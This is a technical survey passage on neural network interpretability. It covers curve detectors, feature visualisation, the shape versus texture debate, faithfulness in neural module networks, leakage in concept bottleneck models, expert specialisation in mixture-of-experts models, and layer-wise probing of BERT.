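The most thoroughly tested label in image networks is "curve detector", which describes units between the edge and part stages. In Circuits, a series of articles, Cammarata, Olah and others tried to explain networks unit by unit and connection by connection. They report curve-detecting units in every vision model they had examined in detail. Their main example is InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google.

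In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues examined how these units respond to curves of different orientations and radii. In the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, curves appear with other things, such as the rims of cups or the outlines of animals, and the unit might be responding to those. That explanation becomes unlikely if the unit's activation rises and falls with the orientation of a plain curve.

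In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues worked out from a network's weights how it detects curves, then rebuilt that method in an artificial network. A curve is a chain of short edges whose direction turns steadily, so a unit can detect one by adding up the activations of suitable edge and line detectors arranged along an arc. Rebuilding tests an account more strictly than looking at the images that activate a unit most, which can fit a wrong label. Weights written to fit a wrong account would probably produce units that behave differently from the originals.

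The units named as curve detectors do detect curves, but they are not the only place where the network does so. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's early layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features out of many. The autoencoders revealed more curve detectors, which filled gaps in the original set. They also split some polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, into simpler features.

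### Pictures made to excite a unit

Many of the pictures that illustrate the edge-part-object account aren't photographs or projections. Researchers make them by starting from an arbitrary image and changing its pixels, step by step, to raise a unit's activation a:

x ← x + η·∂a/∂x

Here x is the image and η is the size of the step. People call this feature visualisation. Google's DeepDream project made such images famous in 2015, and Olah's post shows work that built on it. Zeiler and Fergus had already noted that an early version needed a carefully chosen starting image and didn't show how much an input can vary while still activating the unit.

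Geirhos and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found the more basic problem that a unit's optimised picture can be unrelated to what the unit does on ordinary photographs. They built networks in which these pictures showed unrelated patterns of their own choosing. This is possible because nothing keeps the optimisation close to natural images, and a unit can behave differently on images far from them. Nobody had tampered with the well-known networks in this way, but Geirhos and colleagues also found that ordinary networks process optimised pictures very differently from natural images. They also proved that the method is reliable only for a very small set of functions.

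An optimised picture can therefore suggest what a unit detects, but it is poor evidence that the unit's label is accurate. The curve label doesn't depend on such pictures because the drawn curves and the weights support it separately, but many labels for units in late layers have no comparable support.

### Shape or texture

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2019) tested convolutional networks and people on images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane covered in a pattern of clocks. The networks mostly named the texture, while people mostly named the shape. If late layers assembled objects from parts, one would expect networks to recognise things by their shape.

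Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, describe how the test works. It has 1,280 images in 16 categories, made from 160 shape sources and 48 texture sources. With n_s for the number of answers that match the shape and n_t for the number that match the texture, the preference for texture is

n_t / (n_s + n_t)

For ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, this comes to 0.77.

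*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes a network that scores small patches of an image separately and adds up the scores, so it has no information about how the patches fit together. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the right class was among its top five answers for 87.6% of images. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet without recognizing whole shapes, though an ordinary network may use them anyway.

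Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the texture interpretation. They point out that the "textures" in the 2019 images include contours and colour, and cover the background as well as the object, which strengthens the texture signal. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. More generally, a conflict test shows which cue the network follows when two disagree, and this may differ from how much it needs each cue in a normal photograph.

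Burgert and colleagues therefore tested networks and twenty people on 800 photographs from 16 categories, weakening one cue at a time. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 or 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the squares. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths fine detail but largely keeps strong edges. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained. The last two rows show vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image. CLIP learned from images paired with text.

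| | Shuffled 3 × 3 | Shuffled 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

They conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training greatly reduces this reliance. The images were 224 pixels wide, so the squares were about 75 pixels wide in the 3 × 3 grid and about 37 in the 6 × 6 grid. ResNet-50 with basic training keeps most of its accuracy when the larger squares are shuffled, but not when the smaller ones are. It therefore uses more than tiny patches but doesn't depend on whole outlines, although some of the lost accuracy may come from the false edges that cutting creates.

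The comparison between shape and texture is shakier, because the two treatments differ in strength. By the researchers' own measures, a 6 × 6 shuffle leaves about 18% of the shape information, while the smoothing filter leaves about 52% of the texture. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, built their reply on this problem. They measured how far each treatment blurs the differences between categories. Using a fixed set of hand-designed image features, they computed J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, and then

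SDI = 1 − J_treated / J_clean

When they compared blurring and distortion at similar values of this index, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture. But they also changed the treatments, using Gaussian blur to remove texture and smooth warping to disrupt shape. Gaussian blur also weakens edges, so some of the lost accuracy could come from damage to shape. And treatments that damage hand-designed features equally may differ in how much they damage the features a network uses.

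Kim and colleagues found that people often disagreed about which textures the 2019 images contained. In a new test, they showed shape and texture cues in separate images, with categories chosen so that both people and networks could recognise the cues. ResNet-50's texture preference was then 0.49, close to an even balance. The new test removes the ambiguity about textures, but it also removes the conflict between shape and texture within an image, so 0.49 and 0.77 don't measure quite the same thing.

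The dispute was still open in mid-2026. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (May 2026) presents the texture bias of traditional convolutional networks as established, and the reply by Jiang and colleagues appeared in July. However, none of the results shows these networks relying mainly on an object's overall outline, the pattern that "parts, then objects" suggests.

### Edges are a better label than objects

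The claim that early layers detect edges is well supported for convolutional networks. First-layer weights apply directly to pixels, so the evidence doesn't depend on a choice of photographs or on optimised pictures. The work on curves also shows that later units build on simple detectors. The label "edges" is slightly too narrow, since many early units respond to colour.

The label "objects" is less precise. Some late units track objects, and the network uses them, but the same layers contain units for grass, textures and scenes, and many units that nobody can label. The cues a network relies on also depend on its training images. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite and aerial photographs relied much more on texture than networks for everyday photographs, and that networks for medical images often depended on colour.

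Retraining shows that an object's name can fit a unit only loosely. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, 117 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer changed their best-matching concept, often to one with a similar shape, texture or colour. One unit started as a "white dog detector", which was a fair description of its top images. During retraining, its best match changed to "white", then "crystalline", and finally "waterfall", so the unit still responded to whiteness after dogs were no longer its best match.

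## Parts named before training: reasoning modules, concept units and experts

Once image networks were trained, people named their units by studying what the units responded to. Designers can also choose the names first and build the network around them. A reasoning network can have a part called "find", a medical network can have a unit called "bone spur", and many large language models have parts called "experts". Training then adjusts these parts to lower the error, and a part can help lower the error without doing the job it is named for.

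### Modules called find, filter and count

A neural module network answers a question by running a small program. A parser turns the question into the program, and each step of the program is a module, a small neural network with a name such as "find". For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

The program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs, and checks whether the two numbers match. It is a faithful explanation of the answer only if each module does the job it is named for. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) call this property module-wise faithfulness. Earlier researchers had mostly judged it by looking at a few examples.

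Their picture network receives two images and a sentence, and answers "true" or "false". An object detector proposes 36 boxes per image that may contain objects, and a transformer produces a vector for each box. The find module estimates the probability that each box shows the named thing. The filter module multiplies these probabilities by its own scores, which should leave only the boxes with the named property. Basic training compares only the final answer with the correct one.

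Suppose an image shows a black dog, a brown dog and a sofa. The table gives the intended probabilities and an invented alternative in which the find module does what the filter module was meant to do.

| Box | find, as intended | filter, as intended | find, after drifting | filter, after drifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Brown dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sofa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
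| Count | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After drifting, find selects only black dogs, and filter deselects them if some other dog isn't black. The two counts differ in both versions, so both give the correct answer, "false". Modules can drift this way because the transformer mixes information across all the words and boxes before any module runs. The vector for "dogs" can already contain "black", and the vector for the black dog's box can contain the information that a brown dog is nearby.

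If both dogs were black, the drifted modules would count 2 and 2 and be right again. They would be wrong on a picture of a single brown dog, where both counts would be 0, so training on this sentence pushes find somewhat toward selecting every dog. Training on "There is one black dog" doesn't, because the program for that sentence uses only filter's output, so it doesn't matter how the two modules divide the work.

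Subramanian and colleagues give a real example of this with the sentence "All the dogs are black". Their basic network correctly answered "false", but its find module missed one of the two dogs because it was also doing part of the filtering meant for the filter module.

### How well the modules matched their names

The researchers used two datasets, NLVR2 and DROP. Each NLVR2 example is a pair of photographs with a sentence to verify. DROP contains questions about paragraphs of text, and many of the questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic. People marked the correct output of every module for 536 NLVR2 examples and 215 DROP questions. For this test, the networks received the correct programs, so a parser's mistakes couldn't lower the scores.

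For NLVR2, the annotators drew boxes on the images. A box that a module selected, with a probability above 0.5, counted as right if its intersection over union with a drawn box was also above 0.5. Precision is the share of selected boxes that are right, recall is the share of drawn boxes that the module found, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The detector doesn't always propose a suitable box, so the highest possible F1 was 0.89, averaged over the examples.

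| Network | Accuracy | F1, all modules | F1, find | F1, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without modules | 71.7% | – | – | – |
| Expressive count | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Summing count | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Graph count | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Graph count, isolated words | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Graph count, pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
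| Graph count, isolated words and pretrained modules | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The network with the expressive count module was almost as accurate as the transformer without modules, but its modules mostly didn't do what they were named for. The scoring is strict and counts a loose box around the right object as an error. A more lenient version, which penalises only boxes that miss every drawn box, raises this network's F1 to 0.25, still far below the most faithful network's, which rises to 0.62.

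The design of count explains much of the difference. The expressive version multiplies each box's vector by its probability, adds up the results, and passes the sum through further layers to get a number. Because the vectors describe what is in the boxes, count can do some of the recognition itself. Training can then correct a wrong answer by changing count rather than find. In one example, find gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but count still produced the correct number, three.

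The summing version has no weights of its own. It only adds up the probabilities:

n = Σ p_i, so ∂n/∂p_i = 1

If n is too low, training can increase it only by raising some probabilities, so the whole correction goes to the find and filter modules. But this version counts twenty boxes at 5% each as one object, and it can count one object twice if two boxes cover it. The graph version, which also has no access to the vectors, learns to discount overlapping and improbable boxes with fewer than 300 parameters. Neither design makes the find module choose the right boxes, because a probability of 1 on the sofa adds as much to the total as a probability of 1 on a dog. This may be why both reach only 0.28.

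The other two remedies act on find and filter directly. One isolates the words, so a module receives "dogs" without any trace of "black". Before this change, find[llamas] selected no llamas for a sentence that also contained "eating", presumably because it was restricted to llamas that were eating. The other remedy pretrains find and filter on a separate dataset annotated with object locations. With both remedies and the graph count, F1 rose from 0.11 to 0.47, and accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points compared with the expressive count.

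The names still fitted some inputs much better than others. In NLVR2, where dogs are common, find[dogs] scored 0.71, while find[safety pin] scored 0.05. The relocate module, which should move from an object to a related one, such as from a dog to its tongue, didn't improve on the same measure. Its targets are small, which makes them hard to annotate and to find.

In the DROP network, most modules spread probability over the words of a paragraph. Subramanian and colleagues scored the modules' faithfulness by the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct words, so lower is better. Basic training gave a score of 11.2. The researchers then gave the modules for finding numbers and dates automatically generated hints about their correct outputs. The overall score improved to 6.5, and the find module, which received no hints, improved from 13.7 to 7.6. Answer quality also rose slightly,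 from 65.3 to 65.7 F1, so improving faithfulness doesn't always reduce accuracy.

Designers can also cause drift by leaving a module out. Without the modules for sorting and comparison, the faithfulness score worsened from 6.5 to 8.4 (lower is better). If a question asks for the longest touchdown and no module picks the largest number, the find module has to select the longest touchdown when it should select every touchdown. Including a module that reads the answer straight from the text has a similar effect. In a version trained without example programs, removing this module improved faithfulness from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered answer quality from 63.5 to 60.8.

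Results are mixed on whether faithful modules cope better with new kinds of question. On NLVR2, the least faithful network tended to generalise best to new kinds of program. On DROP, when networks were trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested on minimums and "less than", hints for the modules raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3.

### Units trained to match a concept

Pretraining the find module on object locations is a partial version of a more direct approach, training every named part to do what its name says. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave one layer a single unit for each concept on a list and trained each unit to predict its concept. The later layers receive only these units' outputs. One of their networks graded arthritis in knee x-rays from 10 concepts, such as bone spurs, and another recognised 200 bird species from 112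 attributes, such as wing colour. By the 1986 definition, these units aren't hidden, because the training data specify their values.

Let g be the part of the network that turns an image x into concept values, and f the part that turns those values into an answer. Joint training minimises

L = L_answer(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σ L_concept(g_j(x), c_j)

Here y is the correct answer, c_j is the true value of concept j, and λ sets the weight of the concepts. In sequential training, the researchers train g on the concepts first, then train f on g's outputs. In independent training, they train f on the true concept values instead.

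The units predicted their concepts well, with an average error of about 3% on bird attributes, compared with 9% for linear probes on an ordinary network. The networks' final answers were also close in accuracy to those of ordinary networks. The joint x-ray network had a slightly lower error (0.418 against 0.441 on a scale from 0 to 3), and the joint bird network misidentified 19.9% of birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

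To test whether the later layers used the concepts, Koh and colleagues replaced units' values with the true concept values, as a radiologist might when correcting the network. Correcting two concepts lowered the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint network with λ at only 0.01, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error. Its later layers had learned to use the units' actual outputs, which didn't match the true concepts well enough for a correction to help.

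### Leakage

Information in a concept unit that goes beyond its concept is called leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) gave an example using handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed all images of 4s and 5s, trained two units to output the probabilities of "is 4" and "is 5", and then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two outputs.

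The correct value of both concepts is 0 for every remaining image, so accuracy based on the concepts alone should be 50%, but it was 69%. An image that looks a little more like a 4 gets a slightly higher probability of being one, and these small differences carry information about its shape. An earlier paper, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, had linked leakage to joint training, but the digit units leaked even though they had finished training before the odd-or-even task began.

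Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, the correct answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent properties were present, but the network had units for only two of them. Mahinpei and colleagues measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case gets a higher score than a random "no" case, with ties counting as half. Exactly one of the two listed properties is present in half of the "yes" cases and in half of the "no" cases, so a quarter of all pairs are ties. The true values of the two concepts therefore allow an AUC of at most

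1 − ¼ · ½ = 0.875

The network reached 0.999, so its two units must have carried information about the third property. A spare unit didn't reliably represent the missing property, so adding one didn't solve the problem.

Testing how well a unit predicts its concept doesn't reveal leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use a task where the answer is "c1 or c2". The unit for c1 might output 0.9 when c1 is present, 0.4 when only c2 is present, and 0.1 when neither is. A threshold of 0.5 then recovers c1 perfectly, and one of 0.2 does the same for the answer. The first unit in the exclusive-or network likewise contained both "or" and "and".

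Parisini and colleagues define this kind of leakage using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A unit ĉ1 leaks information about the answer if

I(ĉ1; y) > I(c1; y)

If the two concepts are independent and each is present half the time, c1 provides 0.31 of the 0.81 bits needed to determine the answer, and the invented unit provides all 0.81. When the researchers trained a network on this task with λ = 0.01, the outputs of its c1 unit were distributed more like the answer than like c1. They use a second measure for leakage between concepts, and both measures predicted well how networks responded to corrections.

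In their medical example, a network recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, and its list of concepts includes the tumour's grade but not whether the cancer has spread. The grade unit may come to encode signs of spread as well. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the information about spread, and the new recommendation could be wrong for reasons the doctor can't see.

### Attempts to stop leakage

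*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) draws on a distinction between sufficient and minimal representations. A unit is sufficient if it contains all the information about its concept, and minimal if it contains no other information. Ordinary concept training rewards units for being sufficient but not for being minimal.

The simplest way to limit the extra information is to round each output to 0 or 1. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy back to about 50% on artificial data whose concepts were irrelevant to the answer. Each rounded unit holds at most one bit, but many units together can still hold a lot of information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could describe digit images surprisingly well.

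Much of the recent work is about measuring leakage. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested an information-based measure mainly on artificial data, where they could control the amount of leakage, and the measure followed the expected trends. But a low score doesn't prove that a network uses its concepts properly. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs using the measures from Parisini and colleagues. The ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 for leakage about the answer, and a design with a whole vector for each concept scored 0.098. The lowest score, 0.002, went to a design whose answer doesn't depend on its concepts at all, because it predicts the answer directly from the image.

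*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful. Real lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and a network that can use only the listed concepts may be too inaccurate to be useful. The paper proposes training the network to answer well even when someone has corrected all its concepts, so that the extra information doesn't interfere with corrections. This is a good argument about usefulness, but it doesn't make the units' names more accurate, because a unit with benign leakage still contains more than its concept.

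### Experts and the router

Mixture-of-experts language models replace the MLP in a transformer block with several MLPs side by side, called experts. For each token, a small component called the router chooses a few of them. It multiplies the token's vector h by a matrix P, which has one row per expert:

s = P·h

The model runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. In each layer, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b uses 4 of 32 experts for each token, and OLMoE, another open model, uses 8 of 64. This design is mainly for efficiency, since a model can have far more weights without much more computation per token.

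The name suggests that one expert handles medicine and another handles law, but nothing in the formula refers to subjects. As Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out, the router is a linear map, so tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores:

‖P·h1 − P·h2‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h1 − h2‖

‖P‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. Routing will tend to follow subjects if a layer's vectors are grouped by subject, and grammar if they are grouped by grammar. But tokens with very different vectors can still get the same experts, so shared experts don't imply similar vectors.

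Training can work against specialisation by subject. Without correction, a few experts tend to receive most of the tokens, so developers often add a load-balancing penalty for uneven use. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) point out in *RouterInterp* that if a training batch covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread tokens from the same subject across many experts to use them all evenly.

Wang and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified penalty. They write each token's vector as a shared part plus an individual part, h_i = μ + ξ_i. A router that nearly minimises the penalty must give every expert about the same score for μ, so μ has little influence on which experts are chosen. If a whole batch is about medicine, μ contains much of what makes it medical. Large, mixed batches should weaken this effect.

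### Words, tasks or subjects

Early reports differed on what experts specialise in. "Mixtral of Experts", which describes an open model with eight experts per layer, reported no obvious relation between topics and experts, and the OpenMoE paper reported that routing depended mainly on the token itself. The OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 papers, however, reported that text on different subjects used different experts. Wang and colleagues suggest that Mixtral is unusual because its experts were built from an already trained ordinary model, a method called sparse upcycling.

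Layer depth explains some of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues put the word "apple" in an everyday context and a programming context and recorded which experts gpt-oss-20b used. In the first layer, the model used many of the same experts for both contexts, but the overlap was smaller in later layers. Early vectors depend mostly on the word itself, while later ones also contain information about its context, which the router can use.

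Routing shows which experts run, but not how much each one matters. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) removed many combinations of Mixtral's 256 experts and measured each expert's average contribution to arithmetic, language identification and naming capital cities. The same experts tended to matter for all three tasks in the first six layers, but the important experts differed between tasks in later layers, even though Mixtral's developers had seen no obvious pattern by topic. One first-layer expert mattered for all three tasks, and the model did almost as well without the other seven in that layer. The tasks also differ in question and answer format, so these results can't separate the effects of subject and format.

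Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that an expert usually performs a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They had a language model describe hundreds of experts from the passages where each contributed most. A second model used each description to identify new passages where the expert contributed strongly, which made up half of the test set. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 F1. They also wrote test sentences from the descriptions, such as "the elephant in the room", where the expert should promote the word "room". For a sample of experts in OLMoE, the described expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the target word. When the sentences were written for other experts, the router didn't choose it at all in 80% of cases.

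This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something the experts do, but weaker evidence that they cover everything, because the passages were those where each expert responded most strongly. When Lasy and colleagues tested the same labelling method on ordinary passages, only 15% of which were positive, the average F1 was 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE. Part of the drop comes from the smaller share of positive passages, since answering "yes" every time gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the passages are positive but only 0.26 when 15% are.

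Lasy and colleagues instead used sparse autoencoder features to predict when the router would choose each expert. They sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning and looked at the 20 best predictors for each expert. In gpt-oss-20b, these fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with about 16.6 for a random choice. The researchers expected one group if each expert had a single coherent subject. That expectation is rather strict, since anatomy and diseases could land in different groups, but some combinations are hard to explain as one subject, such as the expert that was active both for C/C++ preprocessor directives and for spices and herbs.

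Such combinations may be efficient, because two topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Other researchers have found "language experts", which are active mainly for particular languages, but Lasy and colleagues reply that an expert often active on Spanish text will still have many other roles. The evidence supports a use claim about Spanish but not a specificity claim.

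The most recent study, *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), finds specialisation by subject at a finer level, in the individual hidden units inside experts. The researchers studied six open models, including Qwen3.6 and GLM-4.7-Flash. They scored each unit by its activation, the router's weight for its expert, and the size of its output weights, then took the top 6.25% for each kind of text. Two separate samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these units, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24% and random sets would share about 6%. Removing a subject's top units showed that the models rely on them.

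These units are spread unevenly over experts that also process text on other subjects. On average, 13–23% of a layer's experts held 66–83% of the units that were important for only one kind of text, and the router favoured those experts for that kind of text. This explains how earlier researchers could see subject preferences in the routing without finding an expert dedicated to a subject such as medicine. The top units also depend on the text's format. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended text in the same category, the top units overlapped by only about 35%, compared with more than 60% for two samples in the same format.

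### What makes a designed name come true

In the picture network for NLVR2, faithfulness rose both when capacity was limited elsewhere and when modules were supervised directly. Replacing the expressive count module with the graph count raised the score from 0.11 to 0.28, because the count module could no longer do find's job. This improvement came without training find on which boxes were right. Training find and filter on object locations then raised the score to 0.36. Isolating the words, which also limits capacity, raised the score more with this supervision (0.36 to 0.47) than without it (0.28 to 0.33).

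Supervision trains a unit to encode its named concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other information. The "is 4" and "is 5" units had correct labels for every training image but still leaked, because nothing limited what else their outputs could carry. Limits on capacity restrict this extra information. But if the designer's list of units omits something the task needs, the network then either loses accuracy or encodes the missing information in a unit named for something else.

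Experts have no subject labels to learn from, and each one is a whole MLP, large enough to do many unrelated jobs. Their names might be easier to justify if each expert had a smaller share of the work. Herbst and colleagues compared 12 models and found that single units inside experts predicted concepts better than units in ordinary MLPs, especially in models that use a small fraction of their experts for each token. But their method picks the best unit from all the experts in a model, so models with more experts also have more chances to contain a good one. Other researchers have found that routing becomes easier to interpret with a very large number of experts, but Lasy and colleagues note that this can take more experts than is efficient.

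## BERT: syntax in the lower layers, meaning in the upper ones

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is a transformer with 12 layers in its smaller version and 24 in its larger one. Google trained it on 3.3 billion words of English, mainly to fill in missing words, and its attention heads can draw on the text on both sides of a position. No part of BERT was designed for grammar or meaning, but within a year of its release researchers had given its layers functional labels, with syntax in the lower or middle layers and meaning in the upper ones.

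These labels match the order of steps in older language software, which often worked as a pipeline. One program tagged each word's part of speech, the next parsed the grammar, and later ones worked out who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same person or thing. The evidence that BERT's layers follow this order comes from probing.

### How to probe a layer

Probing takes six steps:

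1. Choose a property, such as part of speech, and collect sentences in which people have marked it.
2. Freeze the network, so that its weights can't change.
3. Run the sentences through the network and record the activations at every layer.
4. Train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the property from one layer's activations.
5. Measure the probe's accuracy on sentences that it didn't see in training.
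6. Do the same for the other layers and compare the results.

The simplest probe is linear. From the activation vector h at a word, it computes

p = softmax(A·h + b)

Here p gives a probability for each possible label, and training adjusts only A and b. Without the freezing step, training would also change the activations to suit the probe, and the result would describe a different network.

### Eight tasks and two averages

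Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, probed BERT with eight tasks.

| Task | What the probe has to predict |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Whether a word is a noun, a verb, an adjective and so on |
| Constituents | The type of a phrase |
| Dependencies | The grammatical relation between two words, such as subject and verb |
| Entities | The kind of thing a name refers to, such as a person or an organisation |
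| Semantic roles | Who did what to whom |
| Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same thing |
| Semantic proto-roles | Finer properties of a role, such as whether someone acted on purpose |
| Relations | How two nouns are connected, such as cause and effect |

The probe receives only the vectors of the words in question, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must already be in those vectors.

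Tenney and colleagues compared layers in two ways. In one, a single probe receives a weighted mixture of a word's vectors from all layers:

h = γ·(s_0·h_0 + s_1·h_1 + … + s_L·h_L)

Layer 0 is the word's vector before any context, and L is the last layer. The weights s are positive and add up to 1, and γ sets the overall scale. Training adjusts these numbers together with the probe, so a large weight suggests that a layer is useful for the task. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

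centre of gravity = Σ ℓ·s_ℓ

The other comparison uses a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. The gain from layer ℓ is

Δ_ℓ = score with layers 0 to ℓ − score with layers 0 to ℓ−1

and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains, leaving out layer 0:

expected layer = Σ ℓ·Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

Suppose a three-layer network scores 0.80 from the word vectors alone, then 0.90, 0.94 and 0.95 as each layer is added. The gains are 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, so the expected layer is (1 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.01)/0.15 = 1.4.

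In the 24-layer BERT, parts of speech came earliest, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer version had the same general order at similar relative depths. The mixing weights for syntactic tasks tended to be concentrated in a few layers, while those for semantic tasks were spread across the network. For relations and proto-roles, the weights were close to uniform.

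For many tasks, the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that shallow statistics are enough to guess many examples in the early layers, and that only the harder examples need the later ones. This is plausible, but a claim like "syntax is in layers 4 to 8" still depends on which of the two measures one uses.

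Individual sentences often did not follow this order. One sentence given to the 12-layer BERT begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs". In the lower layers, the entity probe labelled "toronto" as a place. After the semantic-role probe had labelled Toronto as the side that lost, the entity label changed to organisation, which is correct because the sentence is about a sports team. In a strict pipeline, the entity label would already be final by then. In another sentence, "china today" is the name of a television network, but the lower-layer probes labelled "today" as a common noun and a date. In higher layers, the part-of-speech label changed first, followed by the entity type and the semantic role.

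Tenney and colleagues searched for ambiguous sentences, so these examples can't show how common such reversals are. They also trained a separate probe for each depth, so some changes of label may come from the probes rather than from BERT. They called the work exploratory and noted that finding a pattern doesn't reveal how the network uses it.

### The reanalysis

The main reply to this claim, *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022), tested how well the published averages matched the order of the pipeline. The expected layer correlated strongly with that order (r = 0.933), but the centre of gravity correlated only weakly (r = 0.319, p = 0.44). With only eight tasks, the weak correlation doesn't rule out a real relationship, but it is poor evidence for one.

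The strong correlation has another possible explanation. In six of the eight tasks, the largest gain came from the very first layer, and in all eight it came from the first four. The tasks therefore differ less in where their gains start than in how quickly they fade. If all 24 layers contributed equally, the expected layer would be

(1 + 2 + … + 24)/24 = 12.5

A task with gradual gains can thus have a high expected layer even if no upper layer is especially important for it. Niu and colleagues found that the unevenness of the gains also correlated strongly with the tasks' order in the pipeline (r = −0.869), with more even gains for later tasks. The order might reflect how gradually the probes improve rather than the depth at which BERT represents each kind of information.

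Niu and colleagues also object to averaging layer numbers, because the numbers give an order but no distances. The average treats the step from layer 1 to layer 2 as equal to the step from layer 20 to layer 21, and nothing guarantees that it is. As an alternative, they used the published charts to rank the layers by their gains and measured how each task's ranking changes with depth. The results still followed the pipeline (r = −0.793), though less closely than the unevenness did. Some order therefore remains without the averaging, but the data fit another description equally well, in which all kinds of information run through the layers in parallel and semantic information is spread more evenly.

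Niu and colleagues also re-examined *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019), which probed each layer of the 12-layer BERT separately. The table gives the layer where each probe did best.

| Kind of task | Best layer |
|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length 3, word content 4 |
| Syntax | Depth of the grammatical tree 6, main constituents 7, two neighbouring words swapped 9 |
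| Meaning | Number of the subject 6, number of the object 7, tense 9, two clauses swapped 9, one word replaced by an odd one 12 |

The surface tasks peak in lower layers than the rest, but all three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic ones peak between layers 6 and 9. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none, is 0.596 between each task's best layer and its level (surface, syntactic or semantic), but only 0.269 without the surface tasks. The best layer often leads by very little. For tense, the scores at layers 6 and 11 differ by only 0.3 percentage points. Niu and colleagues also concede to one of their reviewers that tense and number arguably belong to grammar, so some of the results used as evidence about meaning may reflect syntax.

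Their own probe, GridLoc, learns separate weights for each sentence, over both layers and word positions. Across 20 random starts and 30 rounds of training, τ was 0.503 for all ten tasks but only 0.134 for the syntactic and semantic ones. The preferred layer also varied a lot. On the task with swapped neighbouring words, the standard deviation of the preferred layer across sentences was 2.16 layers in one run and 0.78 in another that differed only in its random start.

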